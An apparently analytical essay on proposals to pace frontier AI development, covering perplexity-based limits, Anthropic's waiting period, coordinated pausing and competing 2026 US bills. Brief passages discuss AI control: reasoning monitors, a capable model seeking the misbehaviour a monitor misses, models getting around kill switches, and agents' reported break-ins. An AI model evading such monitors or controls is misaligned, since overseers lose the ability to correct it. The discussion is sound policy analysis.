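Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which here means using safety rules to protect its own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might have suited the company even if his concern was sincere.

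Parts of the November plan would be easier for Anthropic than for a challenger. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, while a smaller company would have to start paying for testing and supervision just as it became a serious competitor. On the other hand, companies seeking a rule that suits them usually want it to override stricter state laws and protect them from lawsuits. In the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability.

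Whether the wait would favour the leader depends on what "significantly more capable" means, which nobody has defined. Suppose the best model scores 100 on a test, a rival's best scores 90, and the rival then trains one that scores 98. If the phrase means better than any existing model, the rival can use its new model at once, while the leader has to wait each time it sets a new record. If it means better than the company's own last model, the rival has to wait too, and finds it harder to catch up. Anthropic's voluntary promise covers models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the first reading and so burdens the leader more. A legislator worried about regulatory capture could insist on that reading, but it would let a reckless company in second place go as fast as it liked until it took the lead.

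### OpenAI's limits

A waiting period limits what companies do with a model they have already trained. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a way to limit the models themselves. It suggested that developers compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

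log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose the passage is "tea with milk" and each word is one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| with | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| milk | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 4.16, so the log-perplexity is 4.16 ÷ 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

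overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity on its own test text: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That step is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He does not know what the abilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

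Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The 2023 pause letter gave a duration but no condition for resuming training. Pachocki's proposal includes such a condition, though he left the industry to agree on the first limit and the milestone.

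On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers would stop when they missed a milestone, but nobody can show that a company has crossed a limit until the limits have numbers. Perplexity also measures a model against a body of text, so it gives no direct comparison with people, which is what Altman and Brockman say they want to limit.

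One advantage of the measure over a compute threshold is that a model's perplexity reflects gains from better training methods, while its FLOP does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who argues that these gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A developer can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop before it reaches a limit, whereas many tests of dangerous capabilities only work on a finished model.

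#### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good results, and it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two products built on the same base model can therefore have the same official score but very different abilities.

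Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters by comparing open-weight models of different ages whose base models had the same perplexity. The newer models were still better, having improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap would reduce a gain of ten points a year on a general capability index to about five. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to concentrate on whatever it didn't limit.

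Kaplan also objects to that incentive. A cap would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, so it would change how they train models as well as how quickly the models improve.

He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company near a cap wants its model to look worse, the opposite of the incentive on most benchmarks. It could, for example, leave material resembling the test text out of the first stage of training and add it in the second.

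Even honest companies could report scores that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose a second model splits "milk" into "mi" and "lk", giving "mi" a probability of 1/2 and the "lk" that follows a probability of 1. The total is still 4.16, but there are now four tokens, so the log-perplexity falls from 1.39 to 1.04 with no gain in ability. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

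This last problem can easily be fixed by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same text for everyone. The gap left by reinforcement learning is harder to close. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit, perhaps on the compute companies spend on all capabilities research, as Westover and Sheffield suggest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more candidates: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute. These help outsiders see how fast a company is moving, but somebody would still have to choose the level at which it must slow down.

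### An older scheme

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposed another trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the danger and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. Companies could do this voluntarily, sign an agreement, or all hire the same auditor, or a government could require it by law.

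The GovAI scheme stops work when someone has found a particular danger, which makes the pause easier to justify to investors and the public. A perplexity limit applies before anyone has found a danger, so it would guard against abilities that nobody is testing for, but it might also hold back a harmless model. The two could work together, with the perplexity limit as a backstop for the tests.

The weak point of coordinated pausing is that it relies on companies sharing bad news with competitors. In GovAI's survey that year, experts supported notifying rival laboratories even less than they supported notifying the state. A company that reported a danger would stop its competitors as well as itself. This would protect it from losing ground, but could also tempt it to report dangers when it was behind.

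Antitrust law is another obstacle to any agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Muehlhauser suggested a narrow exemption in April 2023. More than three years later, Geoff Penington of OpenAI still listed antitrust among the difficulties when he signed the July letter, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Writing an exemption requires no research breakthrough, so on this point a shortage of people drafting and lobbying looks like a better explanation than a lack of technical methods.

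### Who judges, and who is bound

In early December the companies had not agreed on a measure, a number, or who should be the judge. Pachocki wanted developers to work out shared norms for testing the next models and for challenging the arguments that those models are safe. Amodei wanted to let the government or licensed testers block a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Signers of the July letter had disagreed about who should decide from the start. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to set the pace, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, hoped laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

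Whoever judges whether a milestone has been met would have a great deal of discretion. Suppose the milestone is a better monitor, and a new one catches 95% of the misbehaviour that researchers deliberately plant. A company waiting to go ahead with a model would call that a success. An evaluator might answer that a capable model will look for the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses, and that the planted examples may not resemble how the model would actually misbehave.

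Foreign developers are harder to regulate this way. California could claim authority over any company doing business in the state, and the United States could refuse to let a foreign company sell a model that broke a limit. But the waiting period applies to research inside a company. A laboratory in China can use its new model to build the next one without selling anything to Americans, and US officials could not inspect that work without an agreement and the verification methods to support it. In the meantime, Amodei relies on chip export controls and the American lead.

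Foreign models could also weaken the rule at home. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model nearly as good as the one an American laboratory has just finished. During its 60-day wait, the laboratory could download the Chinese model and use it for the same research, unless the law also covered other companies' models.

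## 2026: competing bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. By early December Congress had three detailed proposals that would let the government block a dangerous frontier model. Their supporters disagreed about who should test the models, what should happen while nobody knows whether a model is safe, and whether a regulator should control the pace of development as well as the release of products.

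### A bargain over state laws

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan finally agreed, citing the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

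That ban went well beyond catastrophic risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the ban would have overridden a California law requiring AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data. Some activists on the left and right wanted far-reaching state rules, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter".

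The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting criticism and in July introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. This restriction was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal law.

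Some critics of the June draft supported the new bill after the sponsors rewrote the terms they had objected to. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance because of its pre-emption. In the sponsors' announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft, also endorsed the bill, according to a later statement on Capitol Releases.

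The FRONTIER Act sorted developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-approved private body, to continuously review its safety work.

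Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had suggested regulating companies by their research spending. The drafters added revenue and compute tests and required a company to meet all three before it left the lowest tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would have stayed there. Supporters quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, argued that tying coverage to large investments would spare smaller companies needless paperwork.

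The bill was tougher than California's law in two respects. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could have cost $90 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

But the rewrite also removed provisions that people had liked. The June draft would have raised the authorised budget of CAISI, the government's testing body, from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The July bill instead gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for having no section that establishes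 the office and for never mentioning CAISI. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, presents the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections as a drawback. The July bill invited members of the public to report incidents, but without those protections an employee who warned the Under Secretary could have lost their job for it.

### The September deadlock

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins in July, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add containment rules. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

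In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected a safety bill from senators of both parties within days. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's bill alongside a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, but gives no timetable for a vote on any of them. Kennedy had pressed witnesses for specific rules three years earlier.

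On 15 September, Roll Call reported concern in both parties but no bill with a critical mass of support. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry's warnings were overstated and said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing that was going to get a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day.

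Some of this opposition had little to do with what the bills said. Johnson warned that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China, but the FRONTIER Act didn't contain one, though Sanders's proposal did, at least for superintelligence. Redrafting could not win over a Speaker who doubted the danger, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had asked for specific provisions, including strong federal standards and independent testing. She opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak standard.

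Even Republicans who took the risk seriously disagreed about where rules should come from. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, after which Congress could turn some of the industry's rules into law.

### Three proposals by December

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, brought forward the MONITOR Act that week.

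*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table also includes the original FRONTIER Act and two narrower bills that were already before Congress. One, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme. The other, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a way to switch off powerful models.

| Bill | What triggers a duty? | What must the developer do? | Who tests or checks? | Who can stop a model? | Liability, state laws and timing |
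|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and spending rise | Report incidents; larger developers publish and follow a safety framework | Private auditors; verification organisations for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Fines up to $1 million per violation per day; overrides similar state rules; three sets of regulations due in 180 days |
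| FRONTIER, revised | Developing advanced AI | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Verification organisations | The government | Stronger state laws survive |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Deploying a high-compute system | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department | Deployment is illegal without compliance | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Lieu–Moran | Having a powerful frontier model | Build in a "kill switch" | – | Department of Homeland Security | – |
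| MONITOR | Releasing an advanced model | Get approval first | Verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE, draft | Deploying a frontier model, even internally | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others; stronger state laws survive; most duties start after 18 months |

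All three December proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy had settled on Commerce in 2024 after asking around, and so had Senator Romney. Drafters also seem to be converging on what counts as a catastrophe. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, also appeared in the original FRONTIER Act and in a draft that Anthropic was privately showing to members of Congress.

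In California, these figures determine which risks a company has to write about, while in Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale, and only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A low figure makes it easier for the government to act, but the requirement that the risk be imminent may make it very hard.

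Drafters disagree about which models to cover. The July FRONTIER Act set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's draft set one of 10^25. Sen. Warner's office (2026) published a bill with no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The bill would cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens, but a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law applied.

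#### The end of pre-emption

None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, quotes Jacobs describing the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, praised it for letting Utah set its own safeguards, so not every Republican made pre-emption of state laws a condition of support.

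Pre-emption may have been Obernolte's condition for supporting the bill. He had sought it from the start, and he was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan was still talking to him. Dropping pre-emption removed the main objection from the left and from safety advocates, but for the moment the bill had lost its Republican co-author.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a trade association was still arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of November, after the industry had lost on the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws, but a month later the company's chief executive proposed leaving states free to go further in most areas.

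### Who should do the testing?

In 2025 Dean Ball published a case for private governance of frontier AI. Under it, the government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored bad conduct. Private bodies can pay technical staff properly and revise a test without a year of rulemaking, which matters because tests keep going out of date.

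The July FRONTIER Act kept the licensed private bodies and would have required the largest developers to hire one, but Trahan's summary included no protection from lawsuits in return.

The obvious weakness is that the developer picks and pays its own verifier. Anthropic's draft would have allowed this as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But if a developer paid a verifier $20 million a year and could switch to another at any time, an unwelcome report could cost the verifier $100 million over the next five years, even if each year's fee was fixed in advance. The FRONTIER Act relied on the Under Secretary to license and oversee verifiers, and on Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. An Under Secretary without a budget would have found it hard to notice if verifiers had lost that independence.

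The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies instead. They would not risk losing a client, and could more easily use secret information about weapons. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would also include some classified tests, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. But the government would have to compete with the companies to hire these evaluators, and they would answer to politicians. A president who considers the danger a hoax could discourage them from reporting it, and one with a grudge against a company could encourage them to find problems there.

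Whether the examiner is a private firm or the Commerce Department, it needs a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Somebody would have to develop those methods before anyone could meet the requirements.

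The standard in the July FRONTIER Act shows how much an examiner might have to guess. A verifier would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of such an event from a 3% chance, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

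### Permission or an order to stop

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the developer release it unless the Commerce Secretary ordered it to stop. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, an approval requirement keeps the model off the market until they can, while a system that relies on stop orders allows its release.

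The FRONTIER Act deliberately made such an order difficult to issue. A verifier who thought a catastrophe was imminent had 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order required a written finding and lasted up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would have cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

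These are sensible protections against an arbitrary official. But an order required an imminent catastrophe, and the most worrying discoveries may not point to one. If a verifier concluded that a company's monitoring was poor and that a model twice as capable would probably evade it, the finding would have been serious but not grounds for an emergency order.

Licensing has the opposite fault, because it delays every harmless model in order to catch a dangerous one. Officials will also get far more blame for approving a model that causes a disaster than for holding up a useful product. Licensing also needs a standard for approving models, which the Center for AI Policy could not supply in 2024. The SAFE AI Act comes closer than the other bills to meeting this need, because the government would set safety standards and the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but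 those standards have not yet been written.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would postpone the choice of how to regulate AI until systems have been tested. Developers would have to submit to the Energy Department's tests before deployment, and the department would use the results to draw up a plan for Congress. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. In 2023 the two senators had proposed licensing outright. Their later bill suits people who want evidence first, although Congress would not have to adopt the plan.

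A kill switch is probably the easiest of these ideas to explain to voters. But like SB 1047's shutdown duty, it would not shut down copies outside the developer's control, and it could fail if the model had already learned to get around the developer's controls.

### The power to limit growth

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

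Congress would be leaving CAISI to decide how to measure capabilities, which Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan were arguing about that same week. Inputs such as training compute are easier to count, but limiting them has a smaller effect than one might expect. Suppose a company would normally use four times as much training compute each year, while better methods triple what it gets from each operation. Its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. If CAISI allowed compute only to double, effective compute would still grow sixfold. If CAISI froze compute, effective compute would still triple, and it would grow faster if AI systems were discovering the better methods.

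The oversight rule is aimed at those systems, but "meaningful" needs a definition. A researcher who approves 1,000 experiments proposed by AI agents in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. CAISI could limit how many experiments each person approves, and an inspector could check this in the company's records. The limit would slow the work considerably, and companies would object.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would collect the information needed to set such limits. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors without human help. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the July letter from AI company employees. Because it would restrict nobody, people who doubt that a slowdown is necessary could support it.

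#### Eighteen months

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem.

If Congress had passed the same law in June 2025, most of it would have taken effect in December 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

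There are good reasons for a delay. The government has to recruit evaluators, place them in companies and write standards, and CAISI's annual budget in 2026 was $15 million. Anthropic's sixfold safety margin illustrates the risk of writing precise standards in a hurry.

But some duties need less preparation than others. Large developers already publish safety frameworks and report incidents in California, so similar federal duties could take effect within weeks. Standards for approving a model could come later. Under the current draft, the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but, for the first year and a half, would lack most of the evaluators needed to judge whether to use it.

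### Acting without a statute

The executive branch was already controlling releases while Congress argued. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. In September, while Trump was attacking the idea of guardrails, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

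The SI Force, a White House body, had reportedly given frontier developers until 31 December, less than four weeks away, to hire external safety auditors. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to bring in most of its duties.

The government acts faster this way but gives up most of the predictability of a rule. A deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor must examine or what happens after a bad report. A company that needs informal approval can't be sure what will satisfy officials, nor can its competitors count on the same treatment. The president can also drop the policy without asking anyone, a serious weakness for people who want it to last.

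The government's informal power over AI releases can be broader than any power Congress would enact. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it already was. A safety advocate might therefore prefer no statute to a narrow one as long as the administration kept blocking dangerous models, while a company might want a narrow statute because it would limit the government's power to block them. That disagreement did not exist in 2023, when the government was not restricting releases.

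### Where the bills stood

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers in September. None of the main safety bills had become law by 4 December.

| Bill | Latest status |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June; the FRONTIER Act replaced its sections on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced as H.R. 9925; no floor vote |
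| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan published a summary on 19 November; Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Introduced in 2025; too little support for floor action by mid-September 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill | Too little support for floor action by mid-September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff introduced it around the start of December |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December; one Republican supporter |

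The bill number comes from *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The number will soon be out of date, because bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

Because there were bill texts to argue about, people who had objected to particular clauses changed their minds, and sponsors gave up pre-emption. People also found new things to disagree about, such as who pays the verifier and whether CAISI should be able to cap growth. The texts had much less effect on anyone who thought no law was needed.

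Public opinion may pressure that last group. A poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, conducted for their publication Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. "Slowdown" could mean a 60-day wait between models, CAISI's limits on growth or Sanders's ban on superintelligence, so the poll does not show which bill those voters would choose.

Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help bills that most Republicans have avoided. Trump can still veto them. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so dozens of Republicans would have to join Maloy.
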